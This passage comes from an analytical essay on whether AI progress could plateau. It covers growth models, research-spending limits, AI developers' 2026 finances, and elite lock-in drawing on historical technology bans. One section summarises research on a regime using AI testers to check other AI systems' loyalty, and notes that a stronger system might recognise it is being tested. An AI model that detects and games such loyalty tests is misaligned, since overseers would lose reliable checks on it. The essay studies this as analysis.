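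The same condition therefore lowers the workers' share and keeps investment profitable. This is a serious problem for the lost-customers argument, which holds only if workers lose their income while owners have nothing worth investing in. As long as people remain a bottleneck, returns on investment may diminish, but firms still need workers and pay them well. Once machines can replace people entirely, owners can earn a good return by building more machines. Lost wages and poor investment opportunities could still coincide for some years if layoffs came faster than new factories and power plants, or for longer if land or minerals ran short.

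Trammell and Korinek express this with an equation. Let *K* be the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, *A* what each machine produces in a year and *B* what each worker produces. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, total output is *AK* + *BL*. The number of machines can grow while the number of workers stays fixed, so output keeps growing and the workers' share falls towards zero.

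Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to build half of another. An owner who gives up one machine's worth of consumption now can have one and a half machines' worth next year and more than 57 in ten years. If the machines also improve, the reward for waiting grows even faster. Owners might save less because they are getting richer anyway. Trammell and Korinek show that saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if owners' willingness to trade consumption now for more later stays within fixed limits. The exception is an owner who becomes satiated, losing interest in additional consumption quickly enough as he gets richer.

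Some owners may well lose interest, but Trammell and Patel give a reason why that might not matter. Suppose two people each have $50 billion that earns 10 per cent a year, and one spends all the income while the other reinvests it. After fifty years the saver has about $5.9 trillion, more than 99 per cent of their combined wealth. Over time, capital ends up with whoever keeps investing. This takes a long time and requires secure property, and it fails if taxes or a ruler redistribute the fortune. It also requires at least one owner who keeps investing, and ownership is already concentrated. The wealthiest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares owned by households, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent.

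Owners could get richer by adding machines without improving them, but the more machines they have, the more an improvement is worth. Trammell and Patel point out that with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, a 1 per cent gain in the robots' efficiency is worth ten times as much as the same gain in the workers'. Owners would therefore have a growing reason to pay for research, though some of it might make machines cheaper or more durable without making them more capable.

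This reply also depends on the growth models' assumption that owners invest everything they save in new capital. The models therefore can't show what would happen if owners preferred to hold cash. They show that owners would have good reasons to invest, but not that demand can't fail. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines more directly whether the income from automation finances enough investment to carry automation further. Shifting income from workers to owners can help finance that investment, because owners generally save a larger share of what they receive, whereas in the lost-customers argument this higher saving causes the slump.

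### When machines and firms buy from one another

If owners invest most of their income, households need to buy only a small share of what the economy produces. A mining company buys robots, a robot maker buys chips, a chip maker buys electricity, and the power company buys metal from the mine. Each company has paying customers and may want better AI to keep its costs below its competitors'.

Trammell and Korinek discuss a case where machines can build machines without human help. The yearly growth rate of the stock of machines is the share of output that owners reinvest, times what each machine produces, minus the share of machines that wear out. If owners reinvest 80 per cent, each machine produces half a machine a year and 10 per cent wear out, the stock grows by 30 per cent a year and doubles in under three years. Consumers don't come into this calculation. If consumer goods still needed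 human labour, consumption could grow slowly even while the machine sector grew quickly.

Some researchers expect software to trade in a similar way. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes AI agents that produce datasets, tools and instructions for other agents to use, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a blockchain system that would let agents pay each other without a bank account or a human signature. These are designs and predictions, and in late 2026 most business use of AI still followed office hours, as Ramp's figures on Sunday usage showed.

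Trade between machines doesn't create money by itself, and somebody has to decide to reinvest the proceeds. But that decision could become a routine that no living person particularly wants. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to pass into family trusts and charitable foundations whose rules limit spending. American foundations generally have to pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. A trust that buys more computing capacity every year because its founder required it would keep paying for AI long after its beneficiaries had everything they wanted.

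*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Historically, that need gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy and wages about 60 per cent, so for now most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. If AI did the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, companies and governments could prosper without giving people much.

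In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments, but their share of spending and their influence shrink. Growth figures look excellent, but almost all activity goes into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that serve no human purpose. In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push institutions this way without anyone planning it, because institutions that kept people in charge would be outcompeted.

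Their argument is conceptual and uses no model or data to estimate how likely either outcome is. Shareholders or governments could also intervene while they still controlled the money and the law. But the argument shows a gap in the case for a plateau. Even if people lost their wages and their say over what the economy produces, as the plateau hypothesis supposes, AI could keep improving without human need because companies, trusts and states still paid for it.

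## How capability growth responds when research spending levels off

Companies, trusts and states might go on paying for AI research but stop paying more each year. What this would do to capability depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists who study growth describe the relationship with a standard equation:

*dA/dt* = *a* · *A*^(1−β) · *R*^λ

*A* is the level of technology, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it improves, and *R* is research input (labour, computing power and money). For AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. If *A* triples, a developer needs a third as much computing power to train a model of the same capability. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding input. When λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the speed of improvement. When λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures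 how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances, and *a* only sets the units.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *a* · *R*^λ / *A*^β. If β is above zero, each advance lowers the growth rate unless research input rises to make up for it.

AI developers have so far offset the growing difficulty of research by rapidly adding staff and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while research staff and the computing power for experiments also roughly triple. This puts λ/β, the ratio of technology growth to research input growth, at about 1. Most fields make less progress for the same growth in input. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a best estimate of about 0.32 for the US economy as a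 whole.

### Level research input

Suppose research input stops growing. If *A* is 1 today and its current growth rate is *g*₀, the equation becomes *dA/dt* = *g*₀ · *A*^(1−β), and its solution is *A* = (1 + β·*g*₀·*t*)^(1/β). After *t* years the growth rate has fallen to *g*₀ / (1 + β·*g*₀·*t*).

If β = 1 and a technology is initially tripling each year, *g*₀ is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. After ten years *A* is about 12 times higher, whereas continued tripling would have made it 59,049 times higher. The first doubling takes eleven months, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before.

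These gains look smaller still on a capability scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. On that assumption, a twelvefold gain in efficiency adds 16 points, an increase that frontier models now achieve in little more than a year. The table shows results for other values of β, with training compute also held level.

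| β | Efficiency after ten years | Growth rate by then | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder to find) | 59,049 times | 110% | 71 |
| 0.5 | 42 times | 17% | 24 |
| 1 | 12 times | 9% | 16 |
| 3.1 (the US economy, if λ = 1) | 3 times | 3% | 7 |

Progress doesn't stop in any of these cases, because *dA/dt* stays above zero as long as research input does. But with β at 1, the second decade adds only about 4 points, barely more than Epoch's margin of error, so an observer would struggle to tell that decade from a plateau.

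Level research spending slows progress less than level research input would, because the same money buys more computing power each year. Suppose a fixed budget buys 20 per cent more research input each year as chips get cheaper. If λ and β are equal, efficiency eventually grows by 20 per cent a year too. That adds about 1.2 index points a year, and larger training runs add about the same amount. The frontier would then take about eight years to advance by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is slow but not a plateau. This growth would continue only as long as chipmakers kept cutting the price of computing, which also takes research.

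With λ and β both at 1, research input would have to fall by around 99 per cent to bring the gain over ten years below 1 index point. Level input gives a gain of 16 points over that period, a cut of half gives 12, and a cut of 90 per cent gives about 5. Short of a near-total cut, progress would stop only if it reached a hard limit, which the equation leaves out. Some parts of AI development have such a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

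### When AI supplies the research

So far, *R* has been something people pay for. AI systems could also supply it, and more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more of them. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As *A* increases, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. This requires no extra spending on hardware, so progress could accelerate even if demand for AI stayed flat.

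The solution for level research input still applies, with β − λ in place of β. If λ is 1 and β is 1.5, efficiency rises 42-fold in ten years, compared with 7-fold when research input is level. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than two years. In reality, some constraint that the equation leaves out would prevent this.

People might still be needed for part of the work. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* explains this case with a simplified version of a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. Research consists of many essential tasks, and people do the ones machines can't. Suppose each advance takes twice as many hours per task as the last, the number of researchers is fixed, and machines take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. The researchers they replace move to the tasks that are left, so the labour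 on each one doubles every thirty years and an advance arrives every thirty years.

In this model, research progresses at the same pace whether machines do 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the tasks, and it accelerates only when they do all of them. A fixed research staff can therefore sustain steady progress as long as automation keeps spreading. This result depends on every task being essential. If researchers could replace some of their experiments with more data analysis, which machines do cheaply, the effect of partial automation would be closer to that of full automation.

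Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and eight other economists tried to measure how strong this loop is now. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This is also the test of whether progress could speed up after demand for AI levelled off.

In this model, progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the return to research, λ/β, which is about 1. The second is the response of the capability index to efficiency, which is about 6.5. The third is how much one extra index point adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well. For progress to accelerate, it would have to be more than about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

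For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at first, but by the end of the period Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. That works out at 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. So the loop isn't yet strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself.

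A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent a point, the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6, which has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to about 0.4. Ten years of otherwise level input would then raise efficiency more than 50-fold instead of 12-fold, and add about 26 index points instead of 16. Those 26 points are still less than two years of progress at the present pace.

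The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they cite range from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at frontier scale to tenfold for the whole development process. If the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is 18 per cent with the 2.5-fold estimate and 7 per cent with the tenfold estimate. The loop may already be strong enough if the tenfold estimate is right. But research input may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold.

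The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest figure is probably higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as some of the best evidence for acceleration, and don't rule out that it will start soon.

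An experiment at METR is among the best evidence against the idea that AI agents could sustain progress after research spending levels off. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run. If that run is typical, AI agents quickly use up the easy improvements, and running more of them adds little.

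Acceleration could also be limited to some parts of AI research. AI systems might get much better at improving algorithms, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, but not at work that is harder to check. Or they might speed up only one part of model development. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one step's share to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Progress would speed up briefly and then depend on the other step.

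### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers test ideas about AI mostly by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If AI systems proposed ten times as many ideas and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. It is unknown how far better ideas can make up for fewer experiments, because the one attempt to estimate this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

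Computing power may also limit how much a better algorithm helps. Much past progress in algorithms has helped large training runs far more than small ones. In an extreme version of this, capability equals training compute times algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Capability would then stop growing some time after spending on hardware levelled off, however clever the human or AI researchers were. The research equation does not include such a limit.

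Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have ever more computing power. With a fixed amount, they would have more reason to look for methods that use it well, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, flat spending on hardware would redirect research without stopping it. Nobody can test this properly while the largest developers keep expanding their computing power.

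In a second loop, more capable models earn more revenue from customers, which pays for the chips and data needed to produce still more capable models. This loop would break if customers no longer wanted better models. Progress would then depend on the software loop alone, which, on present estimates, can't sustain the current pace.

### How long spending can keep growing

Even if demand for AI never weakened, spending on it couldn't grow faster than the world economy for long. In late October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their chips, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware had put their planned spending at about $725 billion, 77 per cent more than in 2025. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 per cent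 on a year earlier.

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund projected world output of about $123.6 trillion for 2026, a figure reproduced in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The four companies' spending is about 0.6 per cent of that. If their spending grew by 77 per cent a year, it would reach a tenth of this output in about five years and all of it in nine. If the world economy also grew by 5 per cent a year, reaching a tenth would take only about half a year longer. Even if spending grew by 40 per cent a year, it would reach a tenth in less than a decade.

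Spending growth therefore has to slow, probably by the early 2030s. Research spending could grow faster than total spending for a while, because data centres serve both research and customers, and developers could give research a larger share. After that, spending could grow no faster than the economy, and AI progress would depend largely on cheaper chips and on AI's own contribution to research.

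The ceiling would rise if AI made the economy grow much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu analyse an economy where machines can do all the work and ideas become harder to find at the rate estimated for the United States. Growth accelerates as long as doubling the stock of machines, including AI workers, raises output by more than about 60 per cent. They give about even odds that, by 2100, widespread automation will be followed by growth of over 30 per cent a year. But their result, like those of Trammell and Korinek, depends on owners continuing to reinvest.

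Investors may limit spending long before it reaches a tenth of output. Bank of America estimates that the largest data centre companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them with negative cash flow of about $163 billion, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. Five of them had issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Meta was also aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

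Shareholders have started to object. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion in market value on 29 October, after it reported slower advertising growth and kept its plans to invest up to $205 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) points out that AI products are also eroding the older businesses that help pay for them. Google's AI answers, for example, have made its search engine less profitable.

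### What AI developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, roughly an eighth of what the four largest investors spent. These figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The total is approximate because OpenAI's figures come from unnamed sources and the two companies have counted revenue differently in the past.

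| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster earlier. It rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). In the second quarter it grew by more than 140 per cent from the quarter before. At 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, so the slowdown doesn't mean that demand has levelled off.

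OpenAI's sales may have leveled off, at least briefly. The company's annualized revenue, which combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, was $50 billion at the end of November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says this was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's own outlook. In late September, Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion, which now looks too high.

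People familiar with the matter blamed the slowdown in OpenAI's sales largely on a weak response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged in September after the launch of GPT-6, which users liked. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was among the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index in November. A higher score evidently doesn't guarantee more revenue, so the loop that runs through customers can stall while measured capability still rises. However, two months of flat sales at one company may only mean that customers preferred a competitor's model.

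If demand leveled off, Anthropic could probably keep research at its present level without new investors, because its revenue nearly covers its costs. OpenAI spends about $2 for every $1 it earns and has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last for some time. Once that ran out, if revenue stayed flat, it would have to cut spending by about half unless investors kept making up the difference. Flat demand could therefore lead to falling research input, because investors have been funding the company in expectation of later growth.

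### A shrinking economy

Progress can end if research input keeps shrinking towards zero, even without a sharp cut. If λ and β are both 1 and input halves every five years, efficiency levels off at about nine times its present level. With constant input, efficiency would pass that level in under eight years and keep rising.

The economist Robin Hanson expects something similar to happen to innovation as a whole. He argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that firms and governments have had little success raising it by other means. Because fertility is falling, he expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then decline, and the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would then "grind to a halt" until fertility recovered, perhaps many centuries later.

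Hanson estimates how much innovation would still occur before progress stops. Suppose the economy doubles every *D* years until the peak and halves every *H* years after it. The shrinking economy produces a finite total, however long it lasts. A growing economy would produce the same total in *T* = *D* · log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years. With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, *T* is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the pre-peak pace. Other assumptions about fertility give between 58 and 92 years.

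AI research hasn't followed Hanson's rule so far. Investors have moved money and talent into it from elsewhere, so its inputs have roughly tripled each year, while the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. The rule becomes more relevant once AI spending can grow only as fast as the economy. One reader of the post objects that innovation historically drove population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from fewer people.

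Hanson allowed that growth could continue if human-level AI became cheap enough to replace the missing people before the decline went too far, but he thought this would be hard to achieve in time. The plateau hypothesis, however, starts from a world where AI already does most paid work, so a falling population would shrink the economy only if the machines' owners let it. If a small group ran only enough farms, factories and data centres for its own needs, the economy would shrink, and innovation would decline too unless the group kept paying for research.

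## Why a small group in control might stop progress, or might not

Whether such a group would keep paying for research depends on what its members want and fear. *What if ASI Leads to Stasis?* (January 2026), an essay, supposes that a few people own a controllable artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person. These owners prefer predictability to growth and would rather stop. The essay draws on Nick Harkaway's detective novel *Titanium Noir*, in which an expensive gene therapy makes people taller, stronger and longer-lived. Publishers Weekly's review puts the number of these "Titans" at 2,000 worldwide.

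The argument for stopping is strongest when the group in control is already rich and safe. Suppose a ruling family has 99 per cent of everything it could want. A more capable generation of AI would supply the last 1 per cent, but the family might also lose everything. If the chance of that is above 1 per cent, the family is better off refusing. A family with only half of what it wants would accept a risk of almost 50 per cent to get the rest. The calculation assumes that stopping is safe, which may not be true.

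*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives an earlier and more careful account of how an elite could cut itself off. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues, like Kulveit and colleagues, that elites would have little reason to look after the population once machines could do its work. The elites might then retreat into "isolated palace households". He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He thinks GDP could shrink dramatically.

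Carvalho also argues that today's policymakers wouldn't contain AI even if they could. Rich countries have promised pensions and health care that they can't afford without growth and can't withdraw without a political crisis, and they see AI as the way to get that growth. But those promises would matter much less to an elite that no longer needed the population's work or consent. The political pressure for growth could therefore disappear at about the time the elite gained full control.

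Nobody in Carvalho's scenario decides to end AI research, though. Growth fails because ownership becomes concentrated, institutions break down and people stop learning to do things that machines do better. His account supports the claim that a few people could shut everyone else out, but gives little reason to think they would stop improving their machines. The economic concentration he describes depends on frontier AI staying expensive. He thought DeepSeek-R1, a capable open model released in January 2025, had made cheap AI much more likely, and cheap AI would spread control among more people.

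### Indifference, fear of rivals and fear of AI

A group could stop for several reasons, and they don't all end the same research.

The mildest reason is indifference: the group has enough and stops paying for research. If it is satisfied with its AI but still wants other advances, it could use its existing systems to work on a cure for a disease or a better power station. AI research would end, but other technology would keep improving. If the group wants nothing new, it would stop funding all research. In both cases research is still allowed, so anyone else with money and chips can continue it, and the group can start again if it changes its mind.

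A ruler who expects an invention to strengthen his rivals has to stop other people from developing or using it. He may suspect anything from weapons and chips to printing presses, so this fear can stop technology in general. But it gives him no reason to go without an invention that he can keep to himself. He could keep an AI model in a guarded data centre, whereas a railway is useful only if many people and goods travel on it. Fear of rivals might therefore end public research while secret research kept advancing the frontier, and few people could measure its progress.

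The fear that more capable AI would escape the group's control is a reason to stop only AI research. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes a regime that runs on AI systems and uses other AI systems to test their loyalty. The testing works best if the testers are at least as competent as the systems they examine, because they can then recognise a harmful plan and notice any flaw that would reveal the test. A system more capable than its testers might realise it was being tested. The regime could avoid this problem by never improving its AI, or it could improve its AI in small steps, with several fast testers checking each decision of a slightly stronger system.

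| Motive | Research that stops | Must the group restrain others? | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | AI alone, or everything, depending on what the group still wants | Only if others have the means to continue | A new want |
| Fear of rivals | Any technology that rivals could use | Yes | Complete security, or a threat from outside |
| Fear of losing control of AI | More capable AI | Yes | A reliable way to control it |

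### How AI could make a halt last

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies as they were. *Weak point in "most important century"*, by Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the reasons they couldn't. Rulers die, and much changes when their successors take over. New generations bring new values. Governments have never been able to watch everyone, natural disasters and shortages upset their plans, and foreign armies invade. Karnofsky thinks that advanced technology could remove all of these sources of change except perhaps foreign invasion.

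Finnveden and colleagues explain in more detail how this could happen. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Rebellions have often succeeded because soldiers or security forces joined them or stood aside. A regime whose army, police and administration consisted of loyal AI systems would have no human forces who could do either. The population also could not bring it down by going on strike, because machines would produce its energy and goods.

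The remaining danger is an uprising that the regime's supporters oppose. Finnveden and colleagues think this would fail against what they call a dominant institution, a body with uncontested military and economic power over the world. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people. It could also keep copies of everything it needed in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster could destroy it.

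Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one human-level AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, nearly six times the world output projected for 2026. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades at the slowest of those rates, the surveillance would cost about a sixth of the 2026 output. They doubt that a regime would need nearly that much surveillance, and they expect AGI to make the world much richer. Still, a regime that wanted total surveillance would have to let chips improve, or the economy grow, before it stopped progress.

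Longer lives would extend dictators' rule less than one might expect. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. Loyal AI would protect a ruler from many of these, so it would do more to keep him in power than a cure for ageing would.

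A regime might halt technology to keep its own AI systems' goals from changing. Systems that run a society have to keep learning about it, and what they learn could gradually alter their goals. To guard against this, the regime could store an original copy of a trusted system and restart it for each hard decision. It could also brief many copies slightly differently and follow the majority. But the more the world has changed, the more a restarted copy has to learn before it can judge anything, and the harder it is to tell a corrupted goal from a sensible response to new facts.

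Suppose the founders told their AI to preserve democracy, and somebody later invented a way to copy human minds. The AI would have to decide whether each copy gets a vote, and the founders might have disagreed about that. The question would not arise if nobody invented mind copying. A regime that feared such dilemmas enough could stop philosophical inquiry and then technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues regard this as an extreme measure, because they think technological progress alone is unlikely to change an AI's values.

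A regime that stopped progress would give up economic growth and, in the very long run, its survival. All complex life on Earth is likely to die out in one to two billion years, and leaving the planet would take better technology than today's. This would matter little to a ruler who cared only about the next few thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

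*AGI and Lock-in* also describes a case in which a regime would ban better AI and leave most other technology alone. The regime's own systems might have steadier goals but be less capable than the best possible ones. Anyone who built a better system could then threaten the regime, so it would limit everyone's AI to the level of its own. It could do this and stay in power because human-level AI seems to be enough for that, without superintelligence. Of the routes in the paper from political control to a plateau in AI capability, this is the most direct.

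Finnveden and colleagues say they are mostly assessing what would be feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders couldn't later change, and they think getting the powerful to agree would be a much larger obstacle than the cost. But a regime wouldn't have to commit itself all at once. It could invest in a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, while its members made up their minds. A permanent halt to AI research could begin the same way, as a pause that successive leaders renewed.

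Lock-in also doesn't have to produce a plateau. If a regime's fixed goal were to settle as many planets as possible, its AI systems would pursue better technology as reliably as another regime's systems would suppress it. Karnofsky argues that lock-in becomes more likely with time, because a society that avoids it now can still lock in later, whereas a few years under a government that wants permanence might settle matters indefinitely. If the chance of lock-in were 1 per cent per decade, the cumulative chance would reach 63 per cent after a thousand years. That is a reason to expect some features of society to become permanent eventually, but not that a ban on AI research will be among them.

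### When rulers block technology

Some rulers have kept useful technology out of their countries. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers do this when they expect to lose power because of it. They call this the political replacement effect, by analogy with Kenneth Arrow's point that a secure monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because the innovation replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

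Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a ruler may block a new technology even though he could tax the proceeds, because he can tax them only while he stays in power, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him after he loses it. New technology may threaten his power by enriching a competing class or gathering discontented workers in cities. It can also stir up opposition in unexpected places, so that he no longer knows where to send his troops.

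In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by *α*. The citizens then decide whether to replace him, which is sometimes costly and sometimes easy. His advantage as the incumbent is *μ* if he adopts the technology and *γμ* if he blocks it, where *γ* is at least 1 because new technology unsettles politics. His chance of staying in power is ½ + *μ* if he adopts and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he blocks. The last term is there because citizens resent losing the extra output. Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. Since he taxes a fixed share of output, he adopts when

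*α*(½ + *μ*) ≥ ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1).

Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent and blocking it triples the ruler's advantage, so *α* is 1.1 and *γ* is 3. The value of each choice is the ruler's chance of keeping power times the output he would then tax. That output is 110 if he adopts the technology and 100 if he blocks it.

| Ruler's advantage (*μ*) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
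|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 66 | 70 | Blocks |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 88 | 100 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage over his rivals adopts the technology because the citizens would probably throw him out if he didn't. A fully entrenched ruler also adopts it, because he will keep power anyway and can tax a larger output. Only the rulers in between block it, because they can stay in power without the technology and fear that they would lose power by adopting it.

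Rulers are also less likely to block a technology that brings a larger gain. In this example, no ruler would block it if it raised output by 35 per cent instead of 10. Rulers are more likely to block it when they get large benefits from office that don't depend on technology, such as rents from land, because they then have more to lose and relatively little to gain.

This result weakens the case for elite stasis, which assumes a group with complete control. Like the entrenched ruler in the bottom row, such a group would have no rivals to fear and therefore no reason to block progress. Fear of rivals would be strongest earlier, while a government or a few firms held most of the power but could still lose it. A ban from that period might persist out of habit after the group no longer needed it.

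The model fits indifference better as a reason progress might stop. Acemoglu and Robinson set the cost of adopting a technology at zero and assume that rulers always value more income. Suppose instead that the entrenched ruler has to pay for the research. He gains 10 by adopting the technology, so he will pay up to 10. But if he already has everything he wants, the extra 10 is worth nothing to him, and he won't pay even a small amount. A secure and satisfied group would therefore have no reason to forbid or fund research. However, the research might cost very little for a group with millions of idle AI systems, and then one curious member could keep it going.

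The objection also doesn't rule out fear of losing control of AI as a reason to stop progress. The entrenched ruler in the model doesn't fear the technology because he stays secure after it arrives. A group that rules through AI can't assume it would stay secure, since a new generation of AI would change what keeps it in power. It might fear its next AI system even if it had no human rivals left. Whether that fear would be justified depends partly on the AI systems' goals.

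### Railways and revolutions

Russia is the clearest case of blocking that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Under Nicholas I (1825–1855), the country built only one railway line. According to the historians they cite, the government feared that industry would concentrate revolutionary workers in cities, that railways would make them mobile and that education would turn people against the monarchy. Russia's industrial output per person rose from 6 to 8 between 1800 and 1860, while Britain's rose from 16 to 64, on a scale where Britain's output per person in 1900 is 100.

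Defeat in the Crimean War ended this policy. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, decided that backward technology left Russia open to attack. He freed the serfs and started building railways on a large scale. By 1913, industrial output per person had reached 20. The old fears also proved correct, as industrial cities became centres of unrest, which culminated in the revolution of 1905.

In the Habsburg Empire, Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The first line had to wait until he died in 1835, but Metternich's government kept the same general policy under the next emperor until the revolution of 1848. This again suggests that political shocks have done more to end stagnation than ageing and death.

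Japan's rulers came closest to closing a whole society to outside change. The Tokugawa shoguns took power after a long period of civil war, wanted stability above all, and virtually prohibited overseas trade. Finnveden and colleagues add that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns, which shows that a government can sometimes reverse a technology as well as delay it. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 convinced the elite that it was in danger, and Japan then industrialised rapidly. The new rulers tightened their control at the same time by leaving much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government and adopting a constitution that kept the oligarchy in charge.

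These cases suggest that a halt lasts until somebody threatens the rulers who imposed it. A dominant institution would face no foreign threat like the Crimean War or the American fleet, so a halt could last much longer than any in the past. But if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the same security would remove the main reason earlier rulers had for imposing one. The historical evidence that an unthreatened group could stop progress for a long time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would want to.

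The comparison with AI has another weakness. Nicholas and Francis delayed railways in their own countries, but they could not stop British engineers from improving the locomotive. An AI plateau requires advances to stop everywhere, and none of these rulers had that much control over a technology.

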